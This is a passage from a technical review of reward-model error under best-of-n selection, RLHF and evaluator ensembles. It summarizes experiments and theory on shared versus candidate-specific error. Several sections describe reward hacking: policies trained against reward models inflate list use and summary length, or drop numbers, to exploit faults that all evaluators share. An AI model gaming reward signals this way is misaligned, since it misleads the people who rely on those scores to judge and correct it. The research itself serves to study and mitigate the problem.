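Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made similar measurements on dedicated reward models, using two datasets in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Their HelpSteer sample has 378 prompts with four answers each, and one person rated each answer. Their HelpSteer2 sample has 519 prompts with two answers each, and each rating combines the judgments of about three people. The table gives the ranges across their six main reward models. It reports rank correlations, which use only the order of the scores and ratings.

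| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-prompt share, human ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Between-prompt share, reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Overall correlation | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.42 to 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

Part of the excess over the human share may come from noise in the ratings rather than shared error. On HelpSteer, the quirks and mistakes of individual raters add variance within prompts, which lowers the human share. Dividing the share by the reliability of the ratings corrects for this, but reliability can't be estimated from a dataset with one rating per answer. Using four estimates of reliability from HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got corrected human shares between 0.32 and 0.55. The highest of these falls within the range of the reward models' shares.

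Rater noise can't explain why the human share on HelpSteer2 is zero, because correcting zero for noise still gives zero. But people rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, and in the much larger training set the two ratings had a correlation of −0.08, as we would expect if raters judged the second answer partly by contrast with the first. That would hide real differences between prompts. The two datasets also differ in their raters and in where the answers came from, and the paper can't separate these influences.

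The between-prompt share of a reward model's score variance can be large even when the between-prompt variance is small. After a linear conversion to the rating scale, the reward models' scores on HelpSteer had a between-prompt variance of 0.09 to 0.16, compared with 0.22 for the human ratings. Their between-prompt shares were high because the converted scores varied even less within prompts.

Prompt length gives more direct evidence of shared error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided the 356 single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 models they tested gave lower average scores to answers to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings barely differed between the halves. For 10 of the 17, the gap exceeded the human gap by more than chance would explain. This makes pooled selection favor short prompts.

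On HelpSteer, the within-prompt correlation for the six main reward models was about as high as the overall correlation, and on HelpSteer2 it was higher. Automated scoring therefore does not always produce the large gap that Landesberg found. That gap appeared where most of the label variance was between prompts and the judge gave many candidates for the same prompt identical scores.

### What the prompt means contain

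Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting reference means made pooled selection worse for all six reward models on HelpSteer. It should have improved selection if differences between prompts' mean scores were mostly error. The subtraction replaced 23 to 50% of the selected answers, and the new answers had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced. Subtracting only a fraction of each mean didn't help either. When they chose the fraction on one half of the prompts and applied it to the other, the best choice was zero in every case but one, where it was a tenth.

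Two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse answers after the subtraction, by 0.10 and 0.22 points. On 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, the pass rate among the selected answers fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, quality fell for five of the six reward models, though one of these drops was within the margin of error.

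To see how much information the prompt means contain, the researchers split each HelpSteer prompt's four answers into two halves and correlated the mean score of one half with the mean human rating of the other. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.31. They are low partly because averages of two answers are noisy; even the human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38. The standard correction for noise in both averages gives an underlying correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so perhaps 15 to 40% of the variance in scores between prompts follows the ratings. The rest could be shared error or real quality that the raters missed.

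Much of the variation in scores between prompts seems to arise because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, scores still clustered strongly by original prompt. But on HelpSteer, prompts' mean scores almost stopped tracking their mean ratings. The six models' correlations had been between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, and with the generic instruction none was above 0.15 and the lowest was −0.03. The agreement between mean scores and ratings therefore seems to depend on the reward model having the actual prompt. However, a generic instruction is an unusual input and may distort the scores in other ways.

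The researchers also estimated how much pooled selection loses because scores misjudge the level of whole prompts. With each prompt's ranking unchanged, taking the best number of answers from each prompt would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Ranking answers perfectly within prompts would then have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points. The first estimate is probably too high, because choosing those numbers in hindsight from single ratings favors answers that were rated too high by chance.

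### Training with right, wrong and missing prompt means

The earlier training experiment, which compared models with and without a penalty for wrong prompt offsets, also had a third condition. The penalty normally pulls a prompt's mean score toward the mean human rating of its answers. In the third condition, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski shuffled these targets so that each prompt got another prompt's mean rating. If the models with correct targets beat the models with shuffled ones, the benefit must come from the information in the targets rather than from simply having a target. The table compares five models of each kind at two sizes, with each model again selecting the top 30% of answers to new prompts.

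| Target for the mean score | Rating of selected answers, 0.6B | Rating of selected answers, 1.7B | Pairs ordered correctly, 0.6B | Pairs ordered correctly, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.297 | 3.345 | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.175 | 3.234 | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| None | 3.202 | 3.226 | 74.2% | 76.1% |

Random selection would have given 2.85. Correct targets led to better selections than either alternative in all five matched runs at both sizes, though they hardly changed how well the models ranked answers within a prompt.

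In another experiment, the researchers trained models on pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested both pooled selection and best-of-4. At 1.7 billion parameters, models trained with correct targets beat those trained with shuffled targets by 0.078 points in pooled selection, but by only 0.021 in best-of-4, which was within the margin of error. This would be expected if the targets mainly correct b(x). However, the separately trained models also ranked some answers to the same prompt differently, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of correcting b(x).

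A pairwise reward model's prompt offsets can be arbitrary, so its between-prompt share depends partly on its training run. In that experiment, five pairwise models with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds, had between-prompt shares on HelpSteer2 ranging from 0.34 to 0.56. Four of the five models trained on ratings had shares between 0.29 and 0.34, and the fifth had a share of 0.46.

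Better selections may not lead to better language models. The researchers trained one language model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered after subtracting each prompt's mean score, and neither of two judges preferred one model's answers to the other's. The judges often gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers changed, so this result doesn't establish that the two filters are equally good.

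### Parts of a score that ignore the prompt

The term b(x) depends only on the prompt, but a score can also contain a part that depends only on the answer. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, call this the prompt-free part and the rest the prompt-related part. In a table with one row per prompt and one column per answer, b(x) is constant along each row, and the prompt-free part is constant down each column.

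A bonus for long answers is prompt-free. Like the stock phrase in the earlier example, it applies across prompts but differs between candidates for the same prompt. The prompt-free part of a score isn't all error, since clear grammar deserves some credit under almost any prompt.

In pairwise training data, two answers rarely appear together under more than one prompt, so a reward model can learn which one people preferred from features of the answers alone. Mao and colleagues tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, by replacing prompts with others from its training data. The score gaps between the same two answers stayed centered on their original values.

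To separate the parts, they take the gap between two answers' scores under many prompts and find the constant that, when subtracted from every gap, makes the first answer's Bradley–Terry chance of being preferred average 50% over the prompts. This constant is the prompt-free gap. A simple search can find it because the average chance falls steadily as the constant rises. Suppose answer A leads answer B by 3, 2 and 1 points under three equally likely prompts. Subtracting 2 leaves gaps of 1, 0 and −1, which give A a 73%, 50% and 27% chance of being preferred, for an average of 50%. The prompt-free gap is therefore 2 points. If the first prompt is the original one, only 1 point of A's three-point lead is prompt-related.

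This method can't measure b(x), which cancels in every gap. Its result also depends on the prompts, because the average weights each prompt by how likely it was to produce those two answers. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced them, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, even if the preference makes sense for that prompt. Mao and colleagues caution that a simple sum of two parts may not suit every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

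The prompt-swapping result is compatible with a test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski that seems to contradict it. They scored each HelpSteer2 answer under its own prompt and four random others. For their six main reward models, the answer's own prompt gave the highest score 88 to 99% of the time. Scores can depend strongly on the prompt while the gap between two answers stays the same, for example if both answers lose three points under the wrong prompt.

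Mao and colleagues used their split to choose training examples. At each step, the reward model trains on pairs in which the preferred answer has a small or negative prompt-free lead, and the other pairs return to the pool for later. In a dataset where the preferred answer was longer in 80% of pairs, this selects more pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test on pairs of answers, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. In an experiment with ordinary preference data, best-of-32 answers chosen by the new reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.7%, against 35.8% with standard training. The improvement was smaller for best-of-4 (38.5% against 33.2%). This fits the theory that recurring error patterns do more harm as n grows, though other differences between the reward models could also explain it.

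### Pairwise accuracy as a predictor

Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of answer pairs they order correctly. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so shared error doesn't affect accuracy. Still, accuracy only loosely predicts the results of optimization. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. They then optimized a language model against each reward model and measured policy regret, the quality lost by not optimizing against the gold standard. The rank correlation between accuracy and the resulting quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

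Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally more useful than having more prompts, especially in small test sets.

In the normal case, accuracy would be enough, because it determines reliability:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√λ)/π

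An accuracy of 75%, for example, means that λ is one half. But some of the reward models that Wen and colleagues tested departed from this relationship. With one gold standard, the gold score hardly fell as n grew to 1,280, while with another it fell for nearly every reward model, including some with similar accuracy. As in the rare-exploit example, accuracy on ordinary pairs may not reveal this difference.

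## Experiments with best-of-n selection

Since the shared error b(x) cancels in best-of-n, any fall in true reward as n grows must come from candidate-specific error. A fall means that the highest-scoring answers are worse than those scoring slightly lower. This is stronger evidence of a problem than a widening gap between score and true reward, which ordinary noise produces even in the normal case.

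### A fault planted among the best answers

Khalaf and colleagues deliberately produced such a fall in true reward. A small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores for them served as the true reward. The team then constructed a faulty score that equaled the true reward for most summaries, but gave better summaries lower scores among the top 5 to 20%. Under best-of-n, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. When only the top 5% were misscored, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 candidates. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it isolates idiosyncratic error completely, but it can't show how often real reward models have such a fault.

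The same paper presents a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise (which the paper calls "reward grokking").

The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose true reward is 0 for the lower half of the scores, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 2 for the top 0.1%. Expected true reward is then 0.40 with one candidate, 0.61 with 3, 0.09 with 40 and 1.26 with 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof uses a classical result about averaging a fixed function under a changing distribution, but here the function also changes with n. Gui and colleagues showed that expected true reward under best-of-n can't have more turning points than the quantile curve Q, so the theorem's conclusion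 does hold if Q turns at most once. Without knowing Q, a developer who sees true reward falling can't rule out a recovery at a larger n.

### Finding the peak

If the curve has a single peak, its slope there is zero. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure, HedgeTune, searches for that point:

1. Collect answers that have both a reward-model score and a trusted measure of true reward, such as the verdict of a stronger but slower model.
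2. Replace each score with its quantile u.
3. For a trial value of n, compute R(n) = Σ t(uᵢ)·(1/n + log uᵢ)·n·uᵢⁿ⁻¹·Δu, where t(uᵢ) is the true reward of the answer at quantile uᵢ and Δu is the spacing between quantiles.
4. Adjust n until R(n) is zero, for example by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval at whose ends R has opposite signs.
5. Round n to a whole number.

The sum approximates the slope of expected true reward with respect to n. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the winner's quantile, and 1/n + log u is the rate at which the logarithm of that density changes with n. This rate is negative below the quantile exp(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 16 that quantile is 0.94, so a slightly larger n makes winners from the top 6% more likely and all others less likely. At the n where expected true reward peaks, the effects of these two changes on it cancel.

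Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on a true reward proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), where u is the score's quantile. This reward is highest at quantile 0.92 and zero for the top score. The expected true reward is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5, and HedgeTune found this peak. If the best answer has a true reward of 1, a single draw averages 0.19, the best of 12 or 13 candidates averages 0.68, and the best of 100 averages 0.27.

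The slope is also zero at a minimum, so if true reward falls before it rises, the procedure returns the worst n unless someone checks the slope on either side. The developer must compute the quantiles separately for each prompt. If the answers to all prompts were ranked together, the top quantiles would contain too many answers from prompts whose answers the reward model overrates, and the shared error b(x) would distort the estimated peak.

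The hardest requirement to meet is labeling enough of the highest-scoring answers. In the rare-exploit example, 2% of candidates scored 6 but had a true reward of −2, so a sample of 50 labeled answers has a 36% chance of containing no exploits. Researchers could not tell from such a sample that true reward peaks at 7 candidates.

HedgeTune can also choose β for soft best-of-n. The slope is then the covariance between the chosen answer's true reward and its quantile for a given set of candidates, averaged over such sets. It has to be estimated by simulation, which the paper reports was numerically unstable even in the simple example.

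### Best-of-Poisson

Ordinary best-of-n can be adjusted only in whole steps. In Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one candidate more than that, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The winner lies below quantile u only if the first candidate does (probability u) and all the extra ones do (probability exp(−μ(1 − u))). The density of its quantile is therefore

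(1 + μu)·exp(−μ(1 − u))

This distribution is close to the exponential form of the optimal KL-penalized policy. When the two have the same mean quantile, their KL divergences from the starting model differ by at most 0.007 nats, so a developer can imitate training with different penalty strengths without training a new model for each.

The match holds only if the reward is the score's quantile, but developers usually train on raw scores. Randomizing the number of candidates also doesn't protect against exploits; any protection comes from choosing a suitable μ. In the rare-exploit example, Best-of-Poisson with an average of 16 candidates selects an exploit 27% of the time, almost as often as ordinary best-of-16 (28%).

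### Falls in trained reward models

To study errors that arise in training, Khalaf and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They used data from Coste and colleagues, which has 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. The team trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 gold-labeled pairs, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped, and used them to score the answers to 800 prompts.

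In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as n grew. In others it fell from the start, so the best choice was a single random answer. In a few it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. The score fell more sharply with flipped labels and with less training data.

Soft best-of-n reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n grew. However, the team chose the β that gave the best gold score, apparently on the same answers. Soft best-of-n includes random choice and ordinary best-of-n as special cases, so with the best β it can never do worse than either. The experiment shows that a good β existed, but not how well a β chosen on some prompts would work on others.

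### Penalizing unusual answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* tests a remedy that fits Gao and colleagues' suspicion that unusual answers cause the fall. A reward model turns each answer into several layers of internal numbers before it produces a score. The researchers trained a small second network on typical answers from the language model to predict the numbers in one of these layers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so its squared error indicates how unusual an answer is. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest score minus a multiple of this error. Training the second network requires prompts but no quality labels.

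The method reverses a technique that trains agents to explore by giving them a "curiosity" bonus for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. Here, the same kind of prediction error lowers the score, which the paper calls "caution".

Llama 3.2 3B generated up to 512 candidates per problem, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. True reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy reached at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

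| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

True reward clearly fell when selection used only the reward model's score. On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. The paper describes accuracy with the penalty as improving steadily with n, but its figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. The second network had trained only on GSM8K. On the two other benchmarks, the penalty alone worked better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score.

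On one GSM8K problem, for example, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to first place. On another, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

Answer format may explain much of the effect. BigBench-Hard includes many multiple-choice tasks, so an accuracy of 1.7% is well below what guessing would achieve. Plausibly, the reward model gave higher scores to answers from which the grader couldn't extract a result. If so, the drop in accuracy came largely from one recurring error pattern, overly high scores for long answers that ignore the format.

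The second network's training target and size both affected the results. When it had to predict the output of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's internal numbers, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger versions cut the prediction error by about half but selected slightly worse answers (78 to 80% correct, against 81 to 82%). The researchers' explanation is that a better predictor also predicts unusual answers well, so its error is a weaker sign that an answer is unusual. An exploit that the language model produces routinely would also escape the penalty, because the second network would have trained on answers like it.

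The paper also proves that the penalty helps in a simplified model where each answer is a vector of normally distributed features. True reward is a weighted sum of the relevant features. The reward model weights these correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones, so its error is normal and independent of true reward. As in the earlier normal case, best-of-n captures a fraction √λ of the possible gain, and true reward never falls. The theory therefore doesn't explain why true reward fell in the experiments.

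If the penalty on irrelevant features is strong enough, the selected candidate's expected true reward stays within a fixed amount of the best candidate's, however large n is. The best candidate's true reward keeps growing with n, so the fraction of it that selection captures approaches 100%. But the proof assumes that the second network trains on answers whose irrelevant features are all zero. In the experiments, the language model that wrote the candidates also wrote the training answers, so the irrelevant features of those answers were not guaranteed to be zero.

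### Checking the highest scores in advance

Gui and colleagues asked whether developers can predict a fall from a labeled sample. They used public data with 32 checkable answers per prompt on five tasks (math, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming). They paired each task with 13 reward models, which gave 65 combinations. For each combination they calculated the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt minus the accuracy of all its answers, averaged over prompts. Shared error doesn't affect the tail excess, because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

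The tail excess was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations, all in programming. Only one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, produced a clear rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at two candidates and ending 5.9 points lower at 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the second candidate on. By 32 candidates, it had dropped by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Falls were rare at this n, but they occurred even with a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

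To test whether the tail excess predicts when limiting n helps, the team split each combination's data in half. They used one half to calculate the tail excess and choose a limit, and the other to measure whether the limit helped. It clearly helped in 9 of 130 cases, 8 of them in programming. The tail excess identified these cases with an AUC of 0.983, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the limit helped ranks as riskier than one where it didn't. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good, at 0.972, and the difference was within the margin of error. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no labels, did worse than chance, at 0.355.

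In the rare-exploit example, accuracy on pairs gave almost no warning, but the reward models that failed here apparently also ordered ordinary pairs badly. A set of 32 answers per prompt also gives little information about a defect in the top 0.1% of scores, so neither measure is reliable evidence about much larger n. One advantage of the tail excess is that it uses the part of the ranking that determines the winner. In the six combinations where the tail excess was negative, limiting n raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, and rank-based soft best-of-n did equally well.

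In another experiment, Gui and colleagues changed only the reward model's input. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. When the input contained both the question and the answer, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy as n increased. When it contained only the answer, accuracy under the Tulu-3 reward model peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256. The answers this model scored in the top 1% were 5.4 points more accurate than average when the input included the question, and 3.1 points less accurate than average when it didn't.

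Some of the errors may have come from the unfamiliar layout of the answer-only input rather than from the prompt-free part of the score. A control experiment that hid the question but kept the usual chat layout showed no clear fall. With another reward model, from the Skywork series, results kept improving up to n = 256 even when the model scored the answer alone.

### Choosing among instructions tested on the same questions

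Developers also select instructions for a language model by scoring each version on its accuracy on a set of test questions. An easy set raises every version's score. This shared error resembles b(x), but it comes from chance and shrinks as the number of questions grows.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, a language model rewrites its own instructions, producing four rewrites per round. Error shared by all four made up about 40 to 56% of the error variance in the rewrites' measured gains. This shared error does not affect how the rewrites rank against each other, only whether the best one beats the current version and replaces it.

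Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the overestimate. Suppose a rewrite is really 4 points worse and its measured gain has a normal error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The rewrite appears better 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 6.1 points, so a real loss of 4 points looks like a gain of about 2.

Hu and Tang estimated the typical quality of rewrites from separate pilot runs and then predicted how far accepted gains would be overstated. For the 72 rewrites accepted in the first round, the predictions were close on average:

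| Test questions | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 points | 9.1 points |
| 64 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 256 | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |

Some individual settings had larger prediction errors than the averages show. With 16 questions, the predicted gain was 5.9 points in one setting and 7.0 in another, while the observed gains were 1.9 and 12.9. Predictions were also too high for rewrites that replaced a previously selected version (9.7 points predicted, 5.2 observed). The model assumes new questions in every round, but the loops reused the same questions, which had already inflated the current version's score.

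Over whole runs, true accuracy usually lagged behind reported accuracy without falling. With 16 questions, the final version's reported accuracy was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256. The noise also reduced real improvement in some settings. On a question-classification task, the smaller model's true accuracy rose 13.7 points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256. On a task of sorting bank customers' requests, reported accuracy rose 12.5 points in loops with 16 questions, but true accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, a difference within the margin of error.

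These experiments kept the number of candidates per round fixed and varied the number of questions, so they don't show how true reward changes with n. Their errors also differ from a reward model's, because more test questions reduce the noise in an instruction's score, while scoring an answer again with the same reward model repeats the same error. The separation of common error from each candidate's own error still applies to reward models.

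*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) examines how to correct the winning score when the candidates are very similar. It tested pools of 105 to 111 prompts on three text-classification tasks. The prompts' results were so strongly correlated that, by two estimates, each pool was equivalent to only 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts. Correcting for the full number of prompts overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction, while using this smaller effective number matched or beat every other method on mean squared error.

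Similar candidates reduce the overestimate because their common error cancels when they compete. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are normal with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the winner of K candidates is overestimated by √(1 − ρ)·σ·m(K) on average. For 105 independent candidates this is about 2.5σ, but with a correlation of 0.89 it is only 0.84σ, about the same as for three independent ones. (The paper's abstract says that correlation inflates the bias, which contradicts its own effective counts.)

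The effective count of three or four prompts is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. On one task, the best of 100 prompts scored 8.8 points too high on 100 questions. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 points, so if the errors are normally distributed, it would take at least 16 independent prompts to produce an overestimate that large on average.

Best-of-n selection with a reward model doesn't require replacing n with an effective number of independent candidates, because the n candidates are already independent draws from the language model given the prompt. Any error they share is part of b(x), and more similar candidates have a smaller spread of e(x, y). To correct the winner's score, a developer therefore needs the spread of errors within a prompt. If half the error variance lies between prompts, using the overall spread would make the correction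 for equally good candidates 41% too large.

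## Errors that several evaluators have in common

Best-of-n favors candidates that the reward model overrates. An obvious remedy is to have several evaluators score each candidate and average their scores, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Split the idiosyncratic error of evaluator j into two parts:

eⱼ(x, y) = c(x, y) + uⱼ(x, y)

The common evaluator error c is the error that all the evaluators make about a candidate, and uⱼ is the error specific to evaluator j. c can change which candidate wins, as in the earlier example of two judges who overrate the same stock phrase.

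### What averaging removes

Suppose each of k evaluators has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, which makes kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error, with the same factor as in Arbuzov's model of biased judges:

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If c and the uⱼ are independent of one another, c has variance ρσ² and each uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the variance from c unchanged and divides the variance from the uⱼ by k.

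With k = 5 and ρ = 0.6, averaging leaves 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of a single evaluator's error variance. The five evaluators therefore remove about a third of the variance, while five independent ones would remove 80%. They reduce it as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 1.47 independent evaluators would, and adding more evaluators with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ = 1.67.

When true reward and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates has a mean true reward of 1.25 with one evaluator and 1.36 with the average of these five. Averaging an unlimited number of such evaluators would give 1.40, and averaging five evaluators with independent errors would give 1.61. Averaging also raises the common error's share of the winner's overestimate, from 60% with one evaluator to 88% (0.6/0.68) with five.

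### Two early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score (worst-case scoring), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single reward model's. When a quarter of the training labels were flipped, they were about 75% higher. With these noisy labels, the gold score still fell with many candidates when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used either of the two more cautious rules. The rules differed little on individual prompts, though. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, worst-case scoring beat a single reward model in 58.3%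 of comparisons, and the mean did in 57.8%.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty prevented the decline with no notable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. When the policy trained on the mean of the five scores with noisy labels, the variance among those scores grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the policy was exploiting individual reward models. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only 20%.

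Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the pretraining seed. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the seed, and made five reward models from each. They could then compare ensembles whose five members all came from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose five members each came from a different one.

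The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, ordered about 71% of pairs of Reddit summaries correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Their differences were clearer when they were used to select summaries. The summary that a reward model scored highest out of 64 was 2.21 points better than a random one by that model's own scores, 1.96 points better by the scores of reward models built on the same pretrained model, and 1.68 points better by the scores of those built on other pretrained models. Some of a reward model's error therefore comes from its pretraining, and an ensemble built on one pretrained model can't average that part out.

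The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting model, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Scores from 3-billion-parameter reward models | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| One pretrained model, mean of five | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| One pretrained model, lowest of five | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretrained models, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
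| Five pretrained models, lowest | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Worst-case scoring did worse than the mean here. It is also sensitive to prompt offsets, which otherwise don't affect best-of-n. If one member scores every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do, its score is nearly always the lowest, and the ensemble acts like a single reward model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

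In reinforcement learning, diverse ensembles delayed the decline. When training used a single 770-million-parameter reward model, loosening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger reward model's score for the summaries from 1.51 to 1.43. When training used the mean of five reward models of that size, built from different pretrained models, the same change raised the score from 1.85 to 2.04. With 220-million-parameter reward models, the score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 for the single model and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the ensemble.

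### Faults that every member had

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained models' outputs. In the chat preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of answers were lists, and the share was about as high after training against three of the five members individually. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and optimization exaggerated this preference far beyond anything in the data. When the team trained summarizers for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers, whether the reward came from the ensemble or any single member. Ensembles brought little improvement on that task, perhaps because the same simple trick earned high scores from all the reward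 models.

The earlier paper was much more optimistic because Coste and colleagues used a gold model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. Any systematic fault in the gold model's preferences therefore counted as correct and could not show up as an error that all ensemble members had learned. The errors they added were random label flips, which favor no particular feature and so are less likely to make the members err in the same way than a consistent human preference for long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and looked for specific faults.

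The ensemble study's own automatic judge had a similar weakness because it was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Replacing it with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, revealed more cases of quality falling at high KL divergence.

The sample answers that Coste and colleagues printed also suggest caution about gold scores. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the models trained by PPO with the two cautious rules named the right one but placed it 43 miles away and 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south. The language model may have been too small to get this right, but a gold score can't reveal such an error if the gold model also fails to penalize it.

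*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit. If the members of an ensemble share a bias, the policy trained against them converges to the policy that scores best on their biased average.

### Why disagreement misses the common error

It is tempting to treat agreement among evaluators as a sign that a score is right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this overlooks. With bars for averages over the evaluators, the gap between one evaluator's score and the average score is

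rⱼ − r̄ = (bⱼ − b̄) + (uⱼ − ū)

True reward and the common error c are in every score, so both cancel in the differences between evaluators' scores. If the evaluators have the same prompt offsets, their mean squared disagreement is on average (1 − 1/k)·Var(u), while the error of their average has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/k. For the five evaluators with ρ = 0.6, the disagreement is 0.32σ² and the error variance is 0.68σ². Five independent evaluators disagree more, at 0.8σ², but their average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.2σ².

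No other statistic computed from the scores can solve this. If every evaluator gives a candidate 5 points, its true reward may be 5, or it may be 3 with a common error of 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to a candidate's true reward and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all scores unchanged. Estimating c therefore requires trusted labels or further assumptions.

If researchers use a stronger judge as the standard, its mistakes look like an error that all the tested evaluators make. In a simulation, the error in the evaluators' average had a variance of 0.625, but measuring it against a standard with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63. Taking the covariance between the errors measured against two different standards gave 0.62. This works only if the standards' mistakes are independent of each other and of the evaluators' mistakes. A standard that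 makes the same mistakes as the evaluators would hide the error they have in common.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the damage that best-of-n can do. If the tails of the average's error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the winner's expected overestimate is at most b̄(x) + √(2v·log n), and its true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most 2·√(2v·log n) on average. The second bound doesn't depend on the offset b̄(x), but it is very loose. For the five evaluators above and 16 candidates, the bound is 3.9, while the actual shortfall in the normal case is 0.4. In the 120 settings that Afrin and Shihab simulated, the shortfall never exceeded 12% of the bound. Rare exploits can also make the required v much larger than the error variance measured in a modest sample.

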